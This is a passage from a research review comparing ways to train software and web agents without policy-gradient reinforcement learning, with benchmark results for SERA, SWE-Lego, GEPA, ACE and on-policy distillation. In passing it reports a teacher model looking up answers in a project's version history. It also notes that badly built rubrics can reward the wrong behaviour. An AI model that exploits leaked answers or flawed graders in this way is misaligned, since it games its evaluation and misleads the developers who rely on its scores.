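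Even comparing patches turned out to be unnecessary. Shen and colleagues trained students on up to 7,400 trajectories, with thresholds ranging from no required overlap between patches to a complete match, and the scores stayed within 2.9 points of one another. A test for differences gave p = 0.066, so filtering may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. They suspect that a student first needs to learn how to search a codebase and turn a request into an edit, which a trajectory with an incorrect patch can also demonstrate. Correctness may matter more once the student has learned this.

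Shen and colleagues trained their best model, SERA-32B, on about 25,000 second attempts without filtering them by overlap. This makes SERA a purer case of imitation than rejection fine-tuning. The student was Qwen3-32B, and the teacher was GLM-4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI. The researchers report that SERA-32B scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. With the smaller window, Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% before this training, and the teacher scored 60.8%.

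The student seems to have learned mainly from the teacher's reasoning. In a separate experiment with 4,200 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller Zhipu model, the student scored 41.0%. When the team removed the reasoning from these trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student scored 23.0%, about the same as before training.

### What SERA cost

Shen and colleagues spent about $2,000 on data and training for an agent that outperformed earlier agents whose code, data and weights are all public. SERA-32B cost more, about $4,300 at their rate of 17 cents per trajectory, which includes training. That figure excludes the first attempts that supplied the requests.

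They also calculate that SERA matches SkyRL-Agent, a system trained with reinforcement learning from the same Qwen3-32B, at a 26th of the cost. SkyRL-Agent used 4,601 hours on H100 GPUs, or $9,202 at $2 an hour, and scored 39.4%. To find what SERA would need for the same score, the team trained students on seven amounts of data from GLM-4.5-Air and fitted this curve:

score = c − a · x⁻ᵇ

x is the cost, c is the score at which the curve levels off, and a and b control how quickly it gets there. The curve reaches 39.4% at $352, and $9,202 is about 26 times that cost.

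This estimate lies between two measured results, 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560. But those scores differ by less than repeated runs of the same experiment do, so the ratio could easily be 16 or 33. SERA's advantage over DeepSWE, another reinforcement-trained agent, was smaller, at 9.6 times. Neither ratio includes the cost of training the teacher, which is fair for a developer who can download one but leaves out part of the cost of creating the skill.

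### Checked data and bigger datasets

In *SWE-LEGO*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put much more work into checking. They assembled 32,000 tasks with working tests, about 18,400 from real GitHub changes and 13,700 from bugs planted in working code. When the teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted the tasks, it sometimes looked up the answer in a project's version history, so the team removed the later history from each task.

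This produced about 18,000 trajectories. About 14,000 passed all the tests, and another 4,000 found the right files but failed to fix the bug. Adding these partial successes raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter student from 41.0% to 42.2%. The planted bugs were easier than the real ones and supplied 9,100 of the successful trajectories, even though there were fewer planted-bug tasks. A dataset of a teacher's successes therefore tends to contain fewer examples of the hardest tasks.

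Tao and colleagues made two changes to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. One is error masking, which keeps the teacher's mistakes and the resulting error messages in the context but doesn't train the model to reproduce the mistakes. If the teacher requests lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file, the model isn't trained on that command, but it is trained as usual on the teacher's next action, which corrects the mistake. Failed test runs are not masked, since they are a normal part of debugging.

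The other change was a curriculum that began with trajectories of up to 50 turns, then added those of up to 70 and finally those of up to 100.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary SFT | With error masking | With masking and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 52.6 |

The figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified. Most of the improvement came from ordinary imitation of good data. At first, 39% of failures occurred because the agent did not reproduce the bug. That problem disappeared after one pass through the data, and running out of turns became the most common cause of failure. Imitation taught the agent the routine of debugging faster than it improved the agent's judgement, and by the end most failures came from editing the wrong place or writing the wrong fix.

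In the NVIDIA paper *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues used the same teacher to train students in two stages. The first stage used 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher could read and edit files but not run the code. The second used 13,000 trajectories, including unsuccessful ones, in which the teacher had a full working environment. Their 32-billion-parameter agent scored 62.2%, while the teacher scored 69.6% in the same harness. Without the first stage, the agent scored 55.7%.

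Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was a poor agent, scoring 7.0% on the same benchmark according to *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The final agent must therefore have gained nearly all of its ability to fix bugs over many turns during imitation.

Ludwig and colleagues compare their agents with other open ones on SWE-bench Verified. This is a selection, with scores in percent:

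| Agent | Training | 7–8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Dev | RL | 23.4 | – | 36.6 |
| DeepSWE | RL | – | – | 42.2 |
| FrogMini and FrogBoss | SFT and RL | – | 45.3 | 54.6 |
| SWE-Master | SFT and RL | – | – | 61.4 |
| SERA | SFT | 31.7 | – | 54.2 |
| SWE-Lego | SFT | 42.2 | – | 52.6 |
| SWE-HERO | SFT | 52.7 | 60.8 | 62.2 |

These agents differ in their starting models, teachers, harnesses and context windows, and some may have been able to look up fixes in the version history, so the table can't show which method is better. SWE-HERO's lead of 0.8 points over SWE-Master is only four tasks. But the table does show that imitation alone can produce an agent about as good as open agents of the same size that also had reinforcement learning.

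### Two terminal agents with the same starting model

Pi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate over 254,000 teacher trajectories on terminal tasks. The resulting model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, scored 13.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 2.5% before this training. A 14-billion-parameter version trained the same way improved from 4.0% to 20.2%.

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used GRPO on 560 command-line tasks. The reward was the share of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. With this partial credit, the share of tasks on which the model's attempts earned different rewards rose from 49% to 86%, so more tasks provided a training signal. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to an average of 10.7% over eight evaluation runs. The paper's headline figure of 12% comes from the best of those runs, so the average is the fairer comparison with Nemotron-Terminal's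 13.0%.

The 2.3-point gap amounts to two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The reported uncertainty is 2.2 points for Nemotron-Terminal and 1.3 for SETA, and the two teams used different harnesses, so the result is close to a tie.

Imitation needed a huge collection of trajectories to copy, while reinforcement learning needed only a few hundred tasks with tests. SETA still depended on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to generate its tasks and tests, along with the reference solutions that the team used to confirm that each task could be solved.

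### Copying the teacher's bad habits

A student model trained by imitation copies its teacher's unnecessary steps along with the useful ones, even when the teacher's attempts succeed. According to *SWE-TRACE* (2026), fine-tuning on trajectories with repeated tool calls and redundant exploration teaches the student to imitate noisy searching.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) measured flaws in the trajectories that two teachers, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5, produced on SWE-Gym tasks. Among the trajectories that passed the tests, 7.6% of Qwen3-Coder's and 9.3% of GLM-5's had used all 100 steps without finishing properly. About 7% of Qwen3-Coder's file views and about 9% of GLM-5's showed text the agent had already seen. Qwen3-Coder failed to solve 70% of the tasks and GLM-5 failed to solve 65%, so those tasks supplied no examples.

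The paper's method, P2T, uses the fix that a human programmer wrote for each task, which most developers discard. It works backwards from the fix to the facts an agent would need to discover and the order in which it could discover them. For the Django login bug, these facts might include which file contains the login function and that the function queries the database without a username. The agent would then identify the cause, plan the fix, make the edit and test it. Copying the fix directly would teach the student to guess, because the student would see the right edit without any evidence leading to it.

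The teacher then works forwards without seeing the fix. P2T samples several continuations of up to ten steps and may rewrite one step in a continuation so that it leads to a fact the agent could discover next. It scores each step as follows:

progress = newly established facts / facts that were available to discover

A step that establishes one of three available facts scores 1/3. A step that establishes something prematurely, such as a plan for the fix before the cause is known, scores zero. Another check rejects rewritten steps that mention a file or function the agent hasn't encountered, or that draw a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. P2T picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps its first half and repeats the process. At the end, it discards any trajectory whose patch fails the tests.

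With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the student, these were the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Tasks solved | Running cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's successful attempts | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| The same attempts with error masking | 40.6% | $0.95 |
| P2T, same number of trajectories | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| P2T, all trajectories | 50.4% | $0.78 |

Cleaner trajectories account for only 2.8 of the 10.8 points gained, and a difference that small could be chance in a single run on 500 tasks. The larger gain came from adding the rest of the trajectories, many of which were for tasks the teacher could not solve without help. Using P2T's extra computing power for more ordinary attempts by the teacher did not produce the same gain. Removing the check on rewritten steps lowered the score to 43.2%.

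P2T can therefore teach a student to solve tasks that its teacher doesn't solve alone, but it needs human solutions to those tasks. It also relies on tests to reject bad trajectories, so unlike SERA it uses information about outcomes.

Training data should keep some mistakes, because an agent also has to learn how to recover from them. Liang and colleagues deliberately kept successful trajectories in which a test failed before the teacher repaired its patch, but did not measure what those examples added. A student can also pick up habits that made sense only in the teacher's harness. When SERA's developers used their model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it kept trying to call a "submit" command that does not exist there.

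### Where the teachers learned

None of these projects used reinforcement learning on its student, but the teachers had already been trained with it. DeepSeek trained V3.2, which appears to be Nemotron-Terminal's teacher, with reinforcement learning on invented agent tasks. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3-Coder, the teacher for SWE-Lego, SWE-HERO and half of the P2T experiments, describes reinforcement learning on long, multi-turn coding tasks. Zhipu AI's technical reports describe reinforcement learning for GLM-5 and for GLM-4.5, the family that includes GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.6 is an update of GLM-4.5, so it was almost certainly trained with reinforcement learning too.

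Imitation may therefore be a cheap way to pass on what reinforcement learning produced. In SERA's experiment, the student learned almost nothing without the teacher's reasoning, which fits this explanation because developers have used reinforcement learning to improve that kind of reasoning, as in o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But the teachers also learned from pretraining and supervised examples, and nobody has measured how much of what the students copied came from each source. A developer with access to a teacher's earlier versions could find out by comparing a student trained on trajectories from before the teacher's reinforcement learning with one trained on trajectories from after it.

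Imitating a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. GLM-4.6 scored ten points higher than GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified, but students trained on 16,000 trajectories from each scored 47.1% and 46.6%. Something other than the teacher's skill limited the students at that scale. A teacher can also be a poor match for a student that is already strong, as in TMAX, where training on supervised data made Qwen 3.5 9B worse.

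Students can sometimes equal their teacher in a narrow area. The SERA team trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on 8,000 trajectories from each of three Python projects, at a cost of about $1,300 per project. They tested them on SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same project, with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher:

| Project | Student, 32K context | Teacher, 32K | Student, 64K | Teacher, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
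| Django (231 tasks) | 52.2 | 51.2 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Sympy (75 tasks) | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Sphinx (44 tasks) | 37.1 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

A student could plausibly overtake its teacher this way, because it has the project's details in its weights while the teacher has to look them up. But the two leads are only about two tasks each, and both disappear at the longer context length, which the students had not trained on. The table also uses whichever data filter gave the best test result for each project. Without filtering, all three students scored below the teacher. The SERA team treats the match with the teacher as a low-confidence result.

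The same team writes that a student's performance is largely bounded by its teacher's, and that for the most advanced models "reinforcement learning may be the only path to further progress". They did not test this. The SETA team tried reinforcement learning on a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 40% to 43%. The reported uncertainty is 2.5 points, so this is weak evidence of further progress.

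SWE-HERO and the other imitation-trained agents show that an agent can be capable without its own stage of reinforcement learning. A developer who can use a stronger model as a teacher can skip this stage, at least up to the level these agents reached. It is still unclear whether anyone could have built the teachers without reinforcement learning.

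## Learning from outcomes without reinforcement learning on the weights

SERA and SWE-HERO avoided reinforcement learning by training on a teacher model's attempts. An agent can also learn from its own attempts without any reward-driven change to its weights. The developer can keep the lessons in the prompt, train the model to predict the results of its actions, or have a teacher model score what it writes.

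### Rewriting the instructions

A failed attempt leaves a lot of readable text behind, including the agent's reasoning and the error messages it received. Outcome-based reinforcement learning reduces the verdict on all of this to one number. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, instead have a language model read the text and rewrite the agent's instructions, while the weights stay fixed. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, repeats four steps:

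1. It picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the developer's original.
2. The agent attempts a few training tasks with that prompt.
3. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and any comments from the checker, such as compiler errors, and proposes a new version.
4. The agent tries the same tasks with the new version. If the score improves, GEPA tests the new prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

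When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In the first step, GEPA picks a prompt to develop at random, favoring prompts that are the best on more validation tasks. If prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2 and prompt B solves only task 3, GEPA picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. It drops any prompt that isn't the best on at least one task. In a test on four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always developing the prompt with the best average validation score raised it by 6.1 points and tended to get stuck on one idea.

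One of the systems answers HotpotQA questions with two searches. Its original instruction for the second search asked only for a query, given the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA rewrote the instruction so that the model looks for what is still missing. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Reinforcement learning taught Zhai and colleagues' search agent to avoid the similar mistake of repeating its first query.

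Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing two searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
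| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks with between a third and a thirteenth of the attempts. The paper's figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best prompts. The method also works on models whose weights the developer can't change. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 65.2%, and unchanged prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised it to 62.0%.

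But GRPO hardly learned anything on HotpotQA, which makes it a weak baseline there. A run of 24,000 attempts is also short for reinforcement learning (SWE-RL used about 819,000), so the table is good evidence that GEPA learns faster but poor evidence about which method would eventually score higher. GEPA also received feedback on why an answer failed, while GRPO received only the score.

### When reinforcement learning runs for longer

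*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include GEPA's lead developer, reports the most informative counter-result. The experiments again used Qwen3-8B, on predicting a program's output (CodeIO) and on a hard set of HoVer claims. They ran reinforcement learning for much longer. On CodeIO, it ran for 1,100 steps of 256 attempts each, or about 282,000 attempts in total.

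| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and weights | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Both in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

With enough attempts, reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as GEPA on both tasks. Starting with a good prompt did not change its final score, apparently because the model learned the same things in training. In the last row, GEPA updates a set of prompts every six training steps to suit the current model, and the attempts in each group use different prompts from the set. Alternating the two methods this way added two or three points, and on both tasks it matched reinforcement learning's best score with about half as many attempts in total.

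Text feedback helped most where rewards were rare. One artificial task was to find a path through a graph, which the starting model almost never managed. Reinforcement learning alone scored near zero for about 250 steps, while the combined method began to succeed after about 50. When every attempt in a group scores zero, GRPO gets no signal, but GEPA could still learn from the checker's comments on where a path had gone wrong.

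Prompt rewriting also needs a model that follows instructions well. For a mathematics test, Tiwari and colleagues started with a model that followed instructions less well, and nearly all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from changes to its weights.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests separating how efficiently a method finds good behaviour from which behaviours it can reach. On that reading, the two sets of results are compatible, because GEPA searches faster, while changing the weights can produce behaviour that GEPA's prompts did not. The paper also mentions another 2026 prompt-search study in which GRPO's advantage depended on the task. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) adds that several of these methods report especially large gains when the original prompt is weak, so part of what they add may be what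 a careful developer would have written anyway.

A prompt can overfit its training tasks too. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) applied GEPA to a GPT-5.5 agent on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and some lines contained details that looked specific to single tasks. The pass rate on the tasks used for the search rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When the team added new tasks, the optimized agent scored 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. These percentages are consistent with two attempts at each of 12 tasks, and later 22, so the shortfall would be a single attempt. The three researchers also work for RELAI, whose rival method ranked first in the comparison. The seemingly task-specific lines in the prompt are better evidence of overfitting than the scores.

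### Keeping a list of lessons

Rewriting a whole prompt can lose information it contained. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that repeatedly rewrote its own notes on AppWorld. At one step, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next, the model had condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

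The ACE method stores lessons as separate list items. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second works out what helped or went wrong, and a third turns those findings into a few new items. Ordinary code merges them into the list and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole text. Each item has counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful.

ACE learned from AppWorld's training tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model of 671 billion parameters. Task completion rose from 63.7% to 76.2% on Test-Normal and from 41.5% to 57.3% on Test-Challenge. GEPA reached 64.9% and 46.0% using 1,434 attempts, compared with 357 for ACE. ACE did nearly as well (75.0% and 54.4%) when the reflecting model saw what happened during execution but not the correct solutions.

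Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not compare ACE with reinforcement learning, but Pu and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning recipe, CANOPY, on AppWorld. With a 14-billion-parameter model, CANOPY averaged 83.2% on Test-Normal and 66.1% on Test-Challenge. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differ, but it suggests that training can let a small model outperform a far larger one that relies on notes. ACE nearly matched CANOPY on Test-Challenge, at 66.0%, when it could also add lessons after each test task, an advantage CANOPY did not have.

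ACE's gains have been less dependable in tests by other researchers. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ACE and four similar methods on three newer models, using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks and no access to correct answers. When the methods kept separate notes for each benchmark, the average gain across all methods and models was 1.4 points. On AppWorld's Test-Challenge, ACE raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 41.2% to 47.5% but lowered GPT-5.4 from 44.6% to 39.1%. The GPT-5.4 result varied by about six points depending on task order, so the drop may be noise. When tasks from all six benchmarks were mixed together, ACE made the models slightly worse on average. Yan and colleagues think this is because ACE puts all its lessons in the prompt, including those from unrelated tasks.

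### Learning what actions lead to

Both GEPA and ACE need some sign of whether an attempt went well. Websites often give none. For example, a site may accept a form without indicating whether every field was right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Ohio State University train agents on what happens after they act, without scoring it.

At each step of an expert demonstration, the model proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. Researchers carry out these actions and record what follows, such as an error message or a new page. They then use the records in one of two ways.

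The first, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the next situation s′ from the current situation s and the action a:

loss = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

Developers first train the model to predict the environment's text, which they normally mask in reinforcement learning. Learning to predict a booking site's error message for an invalid date, for example, teaches the model something about the site that no successful demonstration would show. Developers then fine-tune the model on the demonstrations as usual.

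In the second, self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action with the results of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. Suppose a shopper wants a blue shirt for under $20. The expert clicked on a blue one for $15, and the model chose a red one for $30. The explanation would mention both the colour and the budget. Training then teaches the model to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

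The team tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Both methods beat plain imitation in every case. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as success rates except for SearchQA, which uses a measure of overlap with the correct answer:

| Benchmark | Prompt only | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
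| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

World modelling worked best in predictable environments, such as WebShop, and self-reflection worked best when a plan had to satisfy several constraints. On WebShop, the methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation learning did with all of them.

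Seeing the consequences of alternative actions seems to matter. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. A model trained only to prefer the expert's actions to its own reached 53.1% before the run collapsed.

The team then applied GRPO to the trained models on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, using the same settings and number of steps each time. Models that had learned from early experience finished higher than models that had only imitated. The gap widened on ALFWorld and narrowed in some other cases, but never reversed. GRPO applied directly to the original model did worst and was unstable.

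Zhang, Chen and colleagues present early experience as a bridge to reinforcement learning, not a replacement. They did not test a plain imitation model that used the same computing power for reinforcement learning as early experience used for its extra data, so it is unknown which route needs less computing power to reach a given score. The method also needs expert demonstrations and an environment where the agent can return to each situation and try another action, which live websites seldom allow. Its WebArena-Lite score is also low. WebRL used reinforcement learning to raise the same Llama model to 42.4% on a similar set of tasks, though it started from a much better imitation-trained version.

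### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, the student makes the attempts and a stronger model scores each token the student writes. It resembles DAgger, except that the teacher gives probabilities instead of demonstrating the right action. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses this loss, called the reverse KL divergence:

loss = E[ log π_student(xₜ | hₜ) − log π_teacher(xₜ | hₜ) ]

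Here xₜ is a token the student generated, hₜ is the text before it, and the average runs over the student's own attempts. Suppose the student assigned a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher assigns it 0.05, the difference in logarithms is 2.3, and the token's advantage is −2.3. If the teacher assigns it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. The loss is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities everywhere.

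GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases where the reasoning first goes wrong, but not the final wrong answer, which follows from what came before. The teacher's scoring doesn't depend on whether the attempt succeeded, so training needs no verifier and can use unfinished attempts.

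Thinking Machines Lab makes three comparisons of training compute, all in mathematics. The first uses Alibaba's figures for Qwen3. After ordinary imitation, the student scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME contest. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

In the second, the lab started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had reached 60% by imitation, and on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The lab estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than further imitation would have, depending on whether the computation used to write the teacher's examples is counted. It did not run the further imitation but extrapolated from the earlier part of the curve to two million examples.

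The third comparison produced the often-quoted figure of 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. The lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of its own starting model. The copy caught up in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for the original, but the original's reinforcement learning had to be done first. The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy takes little computation once it has been found. The experiment is strong evidence that training can put the strategy into a model's weights without repeating the search, but it doesn't show how to avoid the search when there is no teacher.

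None of these comparisons involved an agent. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of a paper on the method's failures, reports that the token-by-token score is unreliable over long tasks, where learning from the student's own attempts is most valuable.

Developers now use the method both with reinforcement learning and in place of it. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, each scoring the student's attempts in its own field. This combines several experts in one model, as ByteDance did by averaging specialised versions of UI-TARS-2. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that lets developers use the teacher's scores alone or add them to GRPO's rewards.

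Distillation can also repair damage from other training. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to train a model without a stronger teacher. They gave one copy of the model a prompt that GEPA had improved, then trained a second copy to match the first without seeing the prompt. In principle this could replace reinforcement learning completely, since GEPA writes lessons from failed attempts into the prompt and the training transfers them to the weights. The second copy did better than the improved prompt alone, but levelled off well below the method that also trained the weights on rewards. The experiment still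 involved some reinforcement learning, because the prompt came from a run that had included it.

### What counts as reinforcement learning

Whether these methods are alternatives to reinforcement learning depends on where the term stops. The main differences are these:

| Method | Who acts | What judges the action | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Teacher or person | Nothing, or a filter on results | Weights |
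| Early experience | Expert, with the model's alternatives | Nothing beyond the expert's choice | Weights |
| On-policy distillation | Model | Teacher's probability for each token | Weights |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Model | Result, with failures discarded | Weights |
| GRPO | Model | Result, with failures penalised | Weights |
| GEPA and ACE | Model | Result and written feedback | Prompt |

Broadly defined, reinforcement learning is any process in which a system tries things and changes so as to get better results. This definition clearly includes rejection fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* also counts as reinforcement learning. It also clearly includes the method in *WebGym*, which the paper calls reinforcement learning although it trains only on successes. GEPA fits too, because Agrawal and colleagues write the goal as a single formula that maximises the expected score over the prompts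 and the weights together. To try to raise that score, GRPO changes the weights and GEPA changes the prompts.

If the term is that broad, the claim that agents need reinforcement learning is nearly trivial. A developer with no better teacher to copy has to find out which attempts went well, and any use of that information would qualify. An engineer who reads failed attempts and edits the prompt would be doing reinforcement learning by hand. The claim still has some content, because even the broad definition excludes SERA, whose students imitated a teacher without any check on results. But the claim gives a developer no reason to choose GRPO over repeated rejection fine-tuning, or to train the weights at all.

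The narrow view reserves the term "reinforcement learning" for policy-gradient updates, which change the weights according to a reward. The term has this meaning in GEPA's subtitle, where prompt evolution "can outperform reinforcement learning". Under this definition, experiments can count against the claim that reinforcement learning is necessary. GEPA, ACE, early experience and rejection fine-tuning all improved agents without policy-gradient updates, so agents can learn from experience in other ways. Defending the claim would require showing that these methods cannot improve agents as much as policy gradients can. Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest this for GEPA on two tasks, but neither is a long task that uses tools.

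The definition also changes how much of an experiment's improvement is attributed to reinforcement learning. The Nebius team's coding agent gained 27.6 points, all of which count on the broad view, but only 18.5 count on the narrow view because the rest came from rejection fine-tuning. *WebGym*'s improvement of nearly 17 points counts in full on the broad view and not at all on the narrow one.

The boundary of the narrow view is hard to draw. Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that the simplest policy gradient with pass-or-fail rewards is the same as fine-tuning on successes freshly sampled from the model. The two differ only with an addition such as subtracting the group's average reward. On-policy distillation raises the opposite problem, because it is a policy-gradient method that learns from a teacher model and not from whether the task succeeded. Thinking Machines Lab runs it on its reinforcement-learning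 code, where it can take as little as a one-line change.

The properties are therefore better considered separately. *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* separates who produces the attempts from how much feedback each attempt gets. The question of necessity also depends on whether the result of the task affects training and whether failures count against the actions that led to them. There is strong evidence that agents need to learn from results wherever no better teacher exists. Much less evidence shows that they need penalties for failure, and it comes mainly from the comparisons on AppWorld's harder tasks and in *WebRL*.

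Even on the narrow view, the prompt-based results don't show that developers could do without reinforcement learning altogether. Both comparisons of GEPA with reinforcement learning used Qwen3-8B, one of the small models that Alibaba distilled from larger ones it had trained with reinforcement learning. GEPA depends on the model's ability to follow instructions.

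## Where the method is practical and how far its results carry over

Outcome-based training can't run without a verifier, so developers would use reinforcement learning first for work that is easy to check, whether they chose it mainly for convenience or thought it indispensable. What they do, and how well their agents perform, on work that is hard to check is therefore more informative. If developers chose the method mainly for convenience, it should help less on such work.

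### What practice costs

*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports on Scale AI, a data company that helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models. Chetan Rane, its head of product for agents and reinforcement learning environments, said in February 2026 that more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures cover only one supplier, and Scale benefits if customers believe that the whole field is moving this way.

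Environments for office work are expensive because someone has to build them. To help a developer train a model to make better slides, a data vendor might build a working copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the grading rubric, according to a November 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. For coding, vendors can buy companies' private repositories, which already contain bugs and the engineers' fixes. Vendors pay a lot for these repositories but don't have to invent the tasks.

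ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers, including but not limited to environments. A vendor can resell a finished environment at almost no cost, but environments lose value as models improve, so vendors benefit from selling to many customers quickly. American developers may pay four or five times as much for exclusive use, which would make sense if a vendor otherwise expected about four or five buyers. Vendors also gain from exaggerating how much their environments help, and developers waste money on ones with bugs or rubrics that reward the wrong behaviour.

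Computing is another expense. Rane said that reinforcement learning needs much more computing than earlier kinds of training because each attempt at a task takes so many calculations. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating attempts took more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning. At 70%, generating attempts twice as fast would shorten training by 35%, while making the weight updates instantaneous would save at most 30%. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running the tests as a further bottleneck for coding agents. It also describes a system, SIMIA, that avoids real environments by having a strong commercial model simulate the tools' responses and the rewards, which again makes the developer dependent on a stronger model.

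These costs count against a simple version of the convenience reading. A developer with access to a better model can ask it for good slide decks and train on them, which ChinaTalk describes as significantly cheaper than reinforcement learning. SERA's cost comparison suggested the same for coding. Developers who still pay for reinforcement learning must either expect it to provide something that copying doesn't or have no better model to copy. For a given skill, the choice can change over time. ChinaTalk suggests that once a model such as GPT-6 Astra makes good slides, other developers might as well use it to produce examples, or even environments, instead of buying them.

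### Why coding came first

Software projects already contain much of what a verifier needs, because programmers who fix a bug often add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Developers can reuse these tests to score an agent's attempts automatically, as SWE-bench does. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call software engineering a natural fit for the method because the work takes many steps but a program can often check the final patch.

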